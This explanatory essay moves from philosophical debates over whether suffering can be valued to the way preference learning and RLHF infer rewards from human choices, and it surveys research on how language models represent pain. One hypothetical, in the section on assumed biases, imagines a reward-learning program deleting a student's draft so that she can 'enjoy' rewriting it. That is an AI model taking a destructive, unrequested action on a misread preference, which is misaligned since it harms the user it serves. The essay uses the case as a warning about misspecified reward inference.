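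In *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, Brady (2021) argues that people like us could not develop virtues such as courage and compassion without suffering. He also thinks suffering helps groups function, for example when people prove their loyalty through an initiation. These are mostly reasons to value suffering as a means rather than for its own sake.

Brady's example of remorse is different. Suppose a woman betrays a friend, apologises and makes amends. She might still refuse a drug that would remove her remorse, because she thinks she ought to feel bad about what she did. In a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Suffering and Virtue* quotes, Brady says that something bad in itself can "form part of a relation that is intrinsically good". The woman's remorse is good as a fitting response to the betrayal, and she wouldn't want it if she had done nothing wrong. Brady adds that much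 suffering has no value of any kind and that we should do what we can to relieve it.

In *Strangers to ourselves*, Delon interprets Friedrich Nietzsche as saying that suffering is valuable when it belongs to a compelling story of achievement in which someone overcomes resistance. Moore would say that the pain in such a story is still bad. On Delon's reading of Nietzsche, the pain's value depends on the story, and someone who values the story can't coherently regret the pain. A climber who agreed with Moore and one who agreed with Nietzsche could both refuse the drug, so their choices wouldn't show which of them was right. Nietzsche also denied that suffering which is good for one person must be good for others.

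### Whether anyone can value suffering as such

Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, argues that nobody who fully understands suffering can value it for itself. His argument has four main steps.

1. Every experience of suffering is unpleasant overall, to some particular degree.
2. To value an experience for itself, a person must be able to feel good about it while she is having it and paying attention to how it feels.
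3. Feeling good about it makes the whole experience less unpleasant, so it is no longer the experience she was supposed to value.
4. To fully understand someone else's suffering, a person has to recreate the feeling in her own mind, so the same thing happens when she tries to value theirs.

Suppose an experience rates −6 on a scale of pleasantness. If the person comes to feel good about it and this adds 2, she is now having a different experience, at −4. Feeling neutral about it would also make it less unpleasant, but disliking it would not, because dislike is already part of suffering.

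Gularte applies this to an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who knows exactly how his victims feel and delights in it. He argues that such a person is impossible, because Caligula's delight would make the suffering he recreates in his mind milder than his victims'. Gularte then adds the premise that something is objectively bad if everyone would be against it once they fully understood it, and concludes that suffering is objectively bad. He accepts that some people will reject this premise. He also says the claim that most needs support is that fully understanding a feeling requires having it, or vividly recalling it, at that moment. Someone who has had a kidney stone seems to understand how bad it was without having to relive it.

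Gularte allows that someone could come to value suffering for how unpleasant it is. He imagines someone who is stung by an insult about her hair while enjoying a lollipop, so that her experience is three parts unpleasant to one part pleasant. Later the lollipop is gone, but she has come to value her suffering for its unpleasantness, and the pleasure of valuing it replaces the pleasure of the lollipop. She suffers as much as before. Gularte says only that this is a new experience, not the one she started with. His argument does suggest, however, that valuing suffering would make it milder.

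Masochism fits this quite well. Swenson describes a masochist who admits that certain pains hurt but enjoys them in some contexts. If she enjoys the experience as a whole, she isn't suffering. She may have mixed feelings, and the unpleasant part may make the rest more exciting, but then the pain is still part of a whole that she values.

People who punish themselves out of guilt are a harder case, because they want the experience to be bad. In *Cleansing the Soul by Hurting the Flesh* (2011), Brock Bastian, Jolanda Jetten and Fabio Fasoli asked students to write about either something unethical they had done or an everyday interaction. Those who wrote about their own bad behaviour then held a hand in ice water for longer than the others and rated it as more painful. The ice water reduced guilt more than a similar painless task did, so the students may have used the pain to feel better, whether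 or not they realised it.

But suppose one of them refused a painless way to get rid of her guilt because she thought she deserved to suffer. An enjoyable punishment would be no use to her, and she might never feel good about her suffering. By Gularte's definition she wouldn't value it, yet she would choose it over a painless alternative. Of all these cases, hers is the closest to valuing suffering for itself. Even so, she wants to suffer because of what she did, and would have no reason to want it if she were innocent. Moore's account of punishment describes her attitude well. He thought that wrongdoing and pain are both bad, and that wrongdoing followed by pain can be less bad than wrongdoing alone, but he saw no reason to think the combination is ever good.

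Swenson's example of an ascetic is a nun-like figure called Frances, who whips herself when she prays. She values the pain as a religious experience, not as atonement. When the state police kidnap and whip her, the sensation is the same, but she begs for mercy. Frances is imaginary, so the example shows at most that such an attitude is possible. The real devotees in Mauritius who pierce their cheeks often do it to fulfil a vow. A painless ritual might not satisfy them, since a gift that involves no sacrifice is a different kind of gift, but this doesn't mean they would welcome the same pain at home. Nietzsche, whom Delon quotes on this point, thought that people had suffered most from the meaninglessness of their suffering, and that ascetic ideals appealed to them because they gave it a meaning.

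### What people say when asked

Surveys give little evidence that people think suffering is good. In *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked participants how many happy and unhappy people a population could contain and still be good on the whole. On average, participants thought it needed more happy people than unhappy people, so they seem to give suffering more weight than happiness. However, they were judging other people's suffering, and might be more accepting of hardships they chose for themselves.

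People don't necessarily want as much happiness as possible, either. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked people in many countries how much happiness they would ideally have. On average, people chose less than the maximum, and they chose even less in cultures that emphasise change and contradiction, such as those of East Asia.

Someone who wants less than the most happiness possible may still want no suffering, since she could feel calm the rest of the time. She may also think that constant happiness would be inappropriate, for example at a friend's funeral. In that case she does want to be able to suffer, but for much the same reason that the woman who betrayed her friend wants to feel remorse. A more informative question would be whether people would keep the suffering in their ideal life if they could have the same relationships and achievements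 without it.

### Whether what people value is valuable

Even if someone valued suffering for itself, her suffering might not be good. People can value things that aren't worth it, as when a man ruins his life for revenge. According to *Intrinsic value* (2026), a university course handout, Moore denied that the good is the satisfaction of desire. On his view, we have to ask what a thing would be worth if it existed entirely alone, and we can't learn that from how many people value it.

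The belief that pain is bad is open to a similar doubt. Street (2006) points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that an animal which relished the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. Natural selection would therefore have led us to think that pain is bad whether or not it is bad independently of our attitudes. If so, nearly universal agreement that pain is bad is weak evidence that it is bad in that sense.

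Street also argues that pain's badness depends on our attitudes, however we define pain. If pain is just a type of sensation, people could in principle like it. A patient with a broken leg might, for example, take a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He would still have reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but it seems odd to insist that the sensation itself gives him another. If instead a sensation counts as pain only when the person is inclined to want it to stop, pain may always be bad for them, but partly because of their attitude to it.

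This is less of a problem for the claim that suffering is bad, because someone who is suffering by definition wants it to end. Her suffering could depend on how she feels and still be bad whatever she or anyone else believes about it. Kahane (2009) argues similarly in *Pain, dislike and experience* that pain can be bad because of how it feels, even if people might not have disliked it.

Several philosophers also reply to Street that we learn pain is bad by feeling it, so we don't have to rely on an evolved belief. Delon objects that people are poor judges of their own minds. They often make up reasons for their choices without noticing, and their culture affects how they interpret sensations. But someone who is wrong about why she chose a job could still be right that her kidney stone feels awful. Delon's objection works better against the step from "this feels awful" to "this is bad in itself",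 because that step is a judgement about the feeling. He concludes only that we can't know whether suffering is bad in itself.

Street and some other philosophers ground value in what people value, so they can't treat the two as unrelated. They can still say that people make mistakes about what is valuable. In the version Street describes, something is valuable for a person if she would still value it after testing that attitude against all her others. Someone who chose the longer cold-water trial might change her mind after seeing a record of how much it hurt, and her choice would then have been a mistake by her own standards. A climber might see an equally accurate record of her worst day on a mountain and still want to go back. On this view, the climb is good for her, pain included, though it might not be good for a friend she persuades to join her.

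## How preference learning turns these choices into a reward

A preference-learning program usually has only a climber's choices to learn from, whereas philosophers can ask what she would think of her climb after seeing an accurate record of it. From those choices, the program must estimate a number for how much she values the climb and perhaps another for the pain. The arithmetic is simple, but a small change in the program's assumptions can change the estimated value of pain from negative to positive.

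### The standard choice model

Most of these programs use the same formula for the probability that someone picks option A over option B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

The rewards R(A) and R(B) are numbers for how much she values each option. The function exp raises e, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets. The number b measures how consistently she picks the option she values more. If the rewards are equal, she picks each option half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A 73% of the time when b is 1 and 99% of the time when b is 5. When b is 0, she chooses at random.

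To fit the rewards, the program calculates how probable the formula makes the choices that people actually made, then adjusts the rewards to make those choices as probable as possible. With only two options, there is a direct solution:

R(A) − R(B) = ln(share who chose A / share who chose B) / b

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how developers use this method to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network learns to predict the reward of any answer from its text, and developers train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

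The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change its output. Comparisons among painful experiences can therefore show which is worst, but they can't show whether any of them is worse than a neutral option, such as staying at home, unless that option is included. Doubling b while halving every reward also leaves the output unchanged, so the results below are given as multiples of 1/b.

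### A run that is both better and worse than a picnic

In Olivola and Shafir's tsunami experiment, some students considered a charity run, some a picnic and some both. The table shows what a program would infer from three of their answers.

| Question | Run | Picnic | Inferred value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? (saw both) | 24% | 76% | 1.15/b lower |
| Would you attend? (saw one) | 76% | 86% | 0.66/b lower |
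| How much would you give? (saw one) | $23.87 | $13.88 | $9.99 higher |

The 1.15 in the top row is ln(0.76/0.24). Only 33 students saw both events, so the true figure could easily be from about 0.3 to 1.9. For the middle row, the program compares each event with staying at home. The last two rows come from the same students but point in opposite directions.

To combine the answers, a program would need an exchange rate between choices and dollars. If b were 0.115 per dollar, the 76% preference for the picnic would also be worth $10. That preference would cancel out the donations, and the program would infer that students don't care which event they attend.

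Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the program. Here, the hidden context is which question each student answered. Giving the program this information would stop it from averaging incompatible answers, but someone would still have to decide which question shows what students value. The donations are probably the worst guide, since students may have given the amount they thought suited the occasion.

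### Reading the cold-water choices

Most people in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the longer trial, which added half a minute of milder pain. Suppose 70% did, and a program is given only their choices and the lengths of the two trials, 60 and 90 seconds. If it assigns the same value to every second of pain, the extra 30 seconds must be worth ln(0.7/0.3)/b, or about 0.85/b. The program would then infer that people like pain, with each second worth about 0.028/b and an hour worth about 100/b.

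Pain ratings don't necessarily prevent a program from inferring that people like pain. In the earlier example, the ratings fell from 8 to 5 as the water warmed, but they added up to 48 for the short trial and 66 for the long one, so a program that bases reward on the total still makes that inference.

A program that models peak–end memory assumes instead that people choose by the average of the worst and last pain ratings, which is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. Under this assumption, most people chose the trial with less remembered pain, so the program infers from the same choices that people dislike remembered pain, with each point worth about −0.56/b.

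Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate a related kind of person, who judges an experience by its best moment rather than by the sum of its moments. She would also choose the longer trial, even if she disliked every second of both, because the pain at its least painful moment is 5, compared with 8 in the shorter trial.

Even after the program infers dislike, it is unclear how it should help, because people's choices in the experiment fit two interpretations. If the program treats the effect of memory as an error, it will try to spare people the extra half-minute. If it treats a better memory as something people value, it will add the half-minute, much as doctors prolonged the procedure in the colonoscopy trial.

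### When half the people love it and half hate it

The 76% preference for the picnic came from 33 students who each ranked the events once, but the formula describes one person who doesn't always choose the same way. A program that pools the students' answers treats disagreement between them as one person's inconsistency.

Suppose half of a restaurant's customers value a very hot curry at +2 and half at −2. They all value a mild curry at 0, and b is 1. The first group choose the hot curry 88% of the time and the second group 12% of the time. Together they choose it half the time, so the program infers a value of 0, which is wrong for every customer. Opinions of chilli's burn were nearly this divided in Rozin's online sample.

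Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a program which pools people in this way ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. Like most voting rules, it gives little extra weight to strong feelings. If 60% of people value an experience at +2 and 40% value it at −20, its average value is −6.8. But the people who hate it can only refuse it every time, so about 53% of choices are in its favour and the program infers a value of +0.11. This is a serious weakness in a program meant to learn how bad suffering is, because extreme suffering should get the largest numbers.

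They also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Ratings can do better, since fitting an ordinary statistical model to everyone's ratings would give −6.8. But that works only if one person's −20 means the same as another's, and people may use pain scales quite differently.

Their remedy is to estimate a range of values for each option instead of a single number. This wouldn't help with only two curries on the menu, because divided and indifferent customers both choose the hot one half the time. Adding a dish that everyone values at +1 would reveal the difference, because indifferent customers would choose the hot curry over it 27% of the time and divided customers 39%.

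A wide range still doesn't show who likes the curry and who hates it. A cautious system could score each dish by the low end of its range. That rule made Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward models less likely to favour harmful chatbot answers, but in the restaurant it would mean nobody gets the hot curry. It would be better to give the program a record of who made each choice, or to ask the customers.

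### From mild pain to severe pain

Most of the pain that people choose is mild, so a program that learns from their choices has to extrapolate to anything worse. Suppose people value exercise that causes a pain of 1, 2 or 3 out of 10 at 5, 8 and 9 respectively. The straight line that best fits these values is 3.33 + 2 × pain. It is within 0.7 of all three values, but it predicts a value of 23.3 for a pain of 10, far above the value of anything they have chosen.

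The same three values also fit this curve exactly:

Value = 6 × pain − pain²

The curve peaks at a pain of 3, falls to zero at 6 and reaches −40 at 10. Nothing in the data supports the line's prediction for severe pain over the curve's, although the two predictions differ by more than 63.

Always fitting a curve is a risky remedy, because small errors in the values can greatly change its predictions. If the last of the three values were 10 instead of 9, the curve would predict −4 for a pain of 10. If it were 11, the curve would become a straight line and predict +32.

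Experiments can reduce the guesswork by including pain that people dislike, as Rozin and Schiller did with their hottest crackers. Hot sauce purchase records would mostly leave out the point where liking turns to dislike, because few people keep buying a sauce that is too hot for them.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that preferences inferred from choices don't extend well to new situations because they leave out people's reasons. His example is an old rule of American law that landowners controlled everything above their land. When aeroplanes made the rule unworkable, Congress and the Supreme Court could limit it without much harm to landowners. To do this, they needed some idea of why people care about owning land. Similarly, a program that knew a marathon runner accepted pain for the sake of an achievement wouldn't predict that she would enjoy a kidney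 stone.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

In each of these examples, the result depended on an assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a program cannot learn the right assumption from behaviour alone, however much data it has.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, R, which represents what she values, and a planner, p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases. The program's only data is the resulting behaviour, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the program can perfectly predict what she would do in any situation. Even so, for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour. Here are four explanations for why a woman runs a marathon every year.

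- She values the achievement, dislikes the pain and remembers it as milder than it was.
- She values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and does it perfectly.
- She values nothing and acts out of fixed habits.
- She hates achievement, likes pain and systematically acts against her own values.

All four make the same predictions about everything she will ever do, so watching her for longer can't help.

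Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, perfect self-expression and fixed habits are among the simplest explanations, since they consist of little more than a description of her behaviour. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each of her biases is.

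If a planner p turns a reward R into a person's behaviour, then a planner that first flips the sign of every reward and then applies p will turn −R into the same behaviour. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who hates pain and is good at avoiding it from someone who loves pain and keeps avoiding it by mistake.

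The proof is limited because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. The point about minus signs is harder to avoid by changing the language, since almost any useful language can express "the opposite" briefly.

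People nevertheless infer each other's values every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they haven't learned from observation alone. For example, people might assume that others are usually fairly good at getting what they want, and that a scream is a sign of something bad. Asking people how they feel doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because moving a slider to "very unpleasant" is also behaviour. We can reasonably assume that people who do this usually mean it, but a programmer still has to build in that assumption.

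### Building known errors into the model

One response is to build particular errors into the choice model, as Evans and colleagues did for people who give too much weight to the present. In their model, something d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience.

Suppose the marathon runner gives the discomfort of a training run a weight of 5 and the fitness she gains the next day a weight of 8, and k is 1. A week before the run, the discomfort counts as 0.63 and the fitness as 0.89, so she plans to go. On the morning of the run, the discomfort counts as 5 and the fitness as only 4, so she stays in bed. A program with the usual choice model would infer from her missed runs that the discomfort outweighs the fitness. A program that allows for impatience and has data on her plans could infer the opposite. The usual model therefore makes effort look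 worse than it is to her, which is the reverse of the earlier error, where ignoring the effects of memory made pain look better.

Evans and colleagues compared their program's explanations with those of human judges. In one experiment, people saw a simulated person set off for a vegetarian café and end up at a doughnut shop. On average, they gave their highest rating to the explanation that she had given in to temptation. The agreement between the program and the judges suggests that it infers motives somewhat as people do, though people may miss the same things.

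A program can also infer the wrong preferences when a person's choices rest on mistaken beliefs. For example, someone may stay away from a haunted house that she would have enjoyed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier work that estimates a person's beliefs about how the world works along with her rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. This matters for hedonic reversals, because a three-year-old who refuses chilli may love it at six.

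A program that assumes the wrong human bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but a program that attributes her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

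### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this danger by having a neural network learn how people make decisions. They used simulated people who moved around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were impatient, some saw only nearby rewards, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. To measure success, the researchers planned with the inferred rewards and calculated what share of the best possible true reward the resulting plan earned.

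Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the network needed either some known rewards or initial training. In one version, the researchers gave it the true rewards for some of the grids, and it achieved 89.5% on average. In the other, they first trained it to imitate a perfect decision-maker, and it averaged 86.4%. A network built on the usual assumption of random mistakes averaged 79.7%. A network that learned decision-making and rewards together, without known rewards or initial training, achieved only 2.6%, which demonstrates the impossibility result in practice.

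The neural network introduced its own errors. When the simulated person made no mistakes, an exact program achieved 98.1%, while the networks that learned from the data achieved about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that these errors far outweigh the benefit of learning biases. That looks too pessimistic, because the exact program averaged only 71.9% across all the simulated people and did very badly with some whose choices were noisy. But the study used only simulated people, and the method requires a person to use the same decision process for a marathon and a dental appointment, which real people probably don't do.

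Giving the network some true rewards could help researchers study pain. They could start with cases where they are confident that people want relief, such as toothache, and learn how people trade pain against money, time and risk. They could then use those trade-offs to interpret the choice to run a marathon. The difficulty is again that people may decide differently in the two settings.

### How mistakes can reveal values

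Chan and colleagues found that some errors make people's values easier to infer, as long as the program knows about those errors. In one of their simulations, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much she valued speed, so her driving revealed almost nothing about her values. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake the car in front if she strongly valued speed and merged if she didn't, so her mistake revealed her preference.

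Random mistakes can be informative for the same reason. If someone never made mistakes, she would turn down a mild pain and an agonising one every time, and her refusals wouldn't show which she minds more. But if she accepts the mild pain 30% of the time and the agonising one 1% of the time, we can infer that she minds the agonising one much more.

But when the program wrongly treated mistakes as random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right type of error was often enough to do much better, even when the program had the error's strength wrong. So accounting for memory may improve a program's estimates of pain even if psychologists never find the exact rule that memory follows. However, these results come from simulations, where the researchers knew the true rewards and errors, which nobody knows for real people.

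### How much a wrong choice model matters

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be fully accurate, even with help from psychology. So it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program using the standard formula will still rank everything correctly if its only mistake is the value of b. It will also identify the best course of action if people choose imperfectly in some other way, provided they take the best action more often than any other. The cold-water choices may fail to meet this condition. If less total pain is really better for people, most of them chose the worse trial.

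Other mistakes can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the inferred reward function can be nearly unrelated to the true one if there is even a tiny error about how much people discount the future or about what their actions lead to, such as how likely a run is to cause an injury.

These are worst cases, and ordinary errors may be milder. Suppose a runner values a medal at 100 and is only just willing to train every day for 100 days to get it. If she discounts the future by 1% a day, each day's training must be worth −0.58 to her. If she discounts it by 2%, each day must be worth −0.31. A program that assumed the wrong rate would misjudge how bad she finds training by a factor of nearly two, which is a serious error, but it would still infer that she dislikes training.

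Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* identifies conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the choice model, so better psychology would reliably improve the estimates. Skalse and Abate object that one of the conditions is hard to interpret, and that the analysis assumes only one reward function fits the data best. That assumption matters because of the minus-sign problem.

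Developers of chatbots are also starting to adjust b. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability, D, that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then give that choice its own b:

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which b falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. The test used questions with known right answers and training data in which three-quarters of the preferences were for biased answers. On the larger of the two question sets, the trained model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 2% when b was fixed. The model hardly improved for the four kinds of bias that the judging model could barely recognise.

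Painful choices don't come with right answers. Suppose a judge decides that the 70% who chose the longer cold-water trial were biased and gives their choices a b of 0.1, while the other 30% keep a b of 1. The best-fitting reward for the longer trial is then about 1.9 lower than for the shorter one, whereas it would be 0.85 higher if everyone had a b of 1. This is a useful correction if the majority misjudged how much the trial hurt, but if they wanted a gentler ending, it reverses the preference of 70% of the people.

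Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable when someone gets a question about probability wrong. It is weaker for the climber and the devotee, because psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such choices are mistakes.

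### The pain people never choose

Even a perfect choice model can learn only from the choices in its data, and records of chosen pain are unrepresentative, partly because people who hate a kind of pain avoid it. Suppose 10 people in 100 value a gruelling exercise class at +2 and the other 90 value it at −3. If only the 10 attend, a program that learns from the gym's records will infer a value of +2, although the average for all 100 is −2.5.

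The pain is also unusual in that it is mostly brief or mild, and people can usually make it stop. Someone who wades into a freezing lake can turn back after three seconds, so her decision to go in is weak evidence of how she would feel if trapped under the ice.

Mistakes about people's alternatives make this worse. Skalse and Abate cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) for the finding that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic. Suppose a marathon runner's real alternative was a weekend at home, but a program assumes she could have had the same medal and pride from a painless race. If she picks the marathon 90% of the time, the program will infer that the pain itself is worth 2.2/b to her.

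Choices about sports, food and films provide almost no evidence about illness, torture or grief, because they include no examples of people refusing these things. People do make choices about severe pain when they ask for an epidural or take morphine after an operation, and including these choices in the data would correct much of the error. But a patient may refuse morphine because she fears addiction or wants a clear head, and a program without this information might infer that the pain hardly bothered her.

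Grief is an even harder case, because people can rarely refuse it without also refusing the love that exposes them to it. A parent who loves her child accepts the risk of grief, just as the runner accepts sore legs. A program that inferred from her love that she likes grief would be making the same mistake as one that inferred from a marathon entry that the runner likes pain, but acting on the mistake would have much worse consequences.

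Work by Skalse and Abate (2023) suggests that more data about mild pain wouldn't be enough. They proved that a reward function inferred with the standard models isn't guaranteed to pick out the best behaviour once actions have different consequences, even if the choice model was right in the original setting. A program that has learned about exercise in a gym, where stopping ends the discomfort, might therefore not choose well in a hospital, where stopping may be impossible.

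### Evidence beyond choices

Ratings during an experience can show whether someone is enjoying it or merely putting up with it. Sotala points out that wanting and liking involve different processes in the brain, and that choices mostly show wanting. The students who clicked on prank pens, for example, may have wanted to find out what would happen without liking the shock. He tentatively suggests that programs should concentrate on what people like. This is a sensible starting point for suffering, but it would miss much of what a climber values, since she may dislike most of the climb. A system designed only to raise her minute-by-minute ratings would have her take a cable car instead. People asked how much they mind a pain may also rate its intensity instead.

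Attempts to stop are closer to suffering, since a person who is suffering wants the experience to end. If people keep pressing a button that ends a pain, even when they lose something by doing so, that is strong evidence that the pain is bad for them. Not pressing it is much weaker evidence that the pain isn't bad. A runner at kilometre 35 may badly want the feeling to end and still refuse to stop, and a student may put up with a shock because she doesn't want to look timid to the experimenter. Some people can't try to stop, such as a patient who is paralysed but awake. People also walk out of experiences that are only boring, so an attempt to stop doesn't always indicate suffering.

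Joint comparisons can help separate pain from some of the things that come with it. If people choose a charity picnic over a painful charity run that raises the same money for victims, they probably didn't want the pain for itself. Comparing an experience with something neutral would also give the program a zero point. Researchers could ask whether someone would rather have an hour of a certain pain or an hour of dreamless sleep. But joint comparisons can make people focus on whatever is easiest to compare. People can easily see that the picnic is more comfortable than the run, but it's hard to imagine in advance the sense of having done something hard for the victims. Choices about a single hour may also fail to show how someone values that hour as part of a longer experience. A climber might prefer to sleep through the worst hour of her climb, but still not want to sleep through the whole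 climb and wake up at the summit.

Considered judgments can help when a person's choices conflict with her ratings. If nearly everyone who saw a full record of both cold-water trials switched to the shorter one, we could reasonably call the original choice a mistake. But reflection doesn't always produce a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values, and that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Someone who has already suffered for a goal also has a reason to decide that it was worth it. If a program chooses which records and arguments to show a person, it may partly create the judgment it then learns from.

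Each kind of evidence has different flaws, so agreement between them would be more convincing than a large amount of any one. If someone rates a pain as very unpleasant, tries to stop it, chooses a painless alternative and still thinks it was bad a month later, a program can be fairly confident that they would rather have avoided it. The climber would give mixed answers, which a single number for her pain wouldn't show. The program would be more accurate if it recorded that she dislikes the pain, values the climb and doesn't want anyone to take the pain away without asking her.

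## What systems trained on human data have learned about pain and effort

A program that infers a climber's values from her choices at least has a record of what she was willing to go through. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts by learning to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing. A model that can predict how a sentence about a burnt hand continues has learned something about how people regard burns. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

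Neither text nor ratings are much like choices about one's own life. A runner usually writes about her marathon after the finish, so text records remembered utility better than experienced utility. Text is also full of what people think they ought to say about suffering, as in eulogies, sermons and advertisements. Raters don't have to live with the answers they choose. A rater can prefer a training plan with a 30-kilometre run to a gentler one without having to do the run, and she may just think the first plan is better written.

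Text often includes people's reasons, which their choices alone don't show. It also describes pain that hardly anyone chooses, such as the pain of a kidney stone.

### Felt pain and painless injury

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for this knowledge inside 25 models from five families. They used sentences about pain, ranging from injuries to grief and humiliation, and sentences about things that resemble it, such as fear, anger and the weight of a blanket. A model represents each sentence as a long list of numbers, so the researchers could subtract one average list from the other:

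Pain direction = average for the pain sentences − average for the other sentences

The researchers removed the main ways in which the other sentences differed among themselves, then scored new sentences by how far they lay in this direction. In every model, a randomly chosen pain sentence in natural language outscored a randomly chosen sentence of the other kind at least 91% of the time. Models trained only to predict text did about as well as those with further training, so this knowledge seems to come from the text rather than from people's ratings.

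The models also distinguished pain from injury. Sentences about injuries that the person couldn't feel scored between about −0.4 and 0.3, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for sentences about felt pain.

It is less clear that the models distinguish pain from suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues count grief as pain, and the words most closely associated with their direction include "worthless" and "rejected", so it may be closer to suffering than to bodily pain. They designed no set of sentences to describe pain that people enjoy, such as the burn of chilli, or pain that doesn't bother them, as in asymbolia. If such sentences scored as high as sentences about a toothache, the models would be treating all pain as suffering.

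### Points against imaginary pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of how models weigh pain. The researchers told nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to score as many points as possible, with each number worth that many points. They added that picking 3 would cause a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version 50 times. When the prompt didn't mention pain, every model picked 3 every time.

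With the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 when the pain was mild and switched once it was strong enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. Keeling and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's choices:

Probability of picking 3 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × pain)))

This is the standard choice model again. β₀ is b times the value of the extra point, and β₁ is −b times the badness of each step on the pain scale. β₁ was −2.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and −1.61 for GPT-4o, so each step cut the odds of picking 3 by 94% and 80% respectively. A model that chooses more consistently has a higher b and therefore a steeper curve, so these slopes alone don't show that Claude gave pain more weight. The switching point, −β₀/β₁, is the pain that exactly offsets one point, and it is a better measure because b cancels out.

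However, the points in this game can't be exchanged for anything, and the pain is only a phrase in the instructions. Some results suggest that the models were responding more to particular words than to the severity of the pain described. Command R+ avoided very strong pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense" but only 8% when it was "excruciating".

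The game also can't show whether models have learned that people sometimes want pain. Keeling and colleagues always attached the pain to the option with the most points, so a model that picked it may only have tolerated the pain for the points. A better test would follow the Zurich study and offer three points with or without pain.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) later extended the test to rewards and penalties described without the words "pain" and "pleasure". In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) could distinguish pain from pleasure in one model's internal activity almost as soon as the model began processing the text, though much of that signal came from the words themselves. Information about intensity was strongest in the middle and later stages. When they shifted the model's internal activity between pain and pleasure at a late stage, its preference between 2 and 3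 shifted too, so the model seems to use this information to choose.

### What models prefer

A broader method is to ask a model for its preferences among many outcomes and work out a value for each. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Their formula gives each outcome an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, which represents how much the model wavers about it:

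P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If a marathon has a value of 1, a rest day has a value of 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model picks the marathon 92% of the time. If the marathon's spread is 2 instead, the model picks the marathon only 69% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled trios formed a loop in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But consistent preferences can still differ from people's. A model could always rank a helicopter ride to a summit above a climb, and a climber would disagree. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against confusing a model's own preferences with the reward function used to train it.

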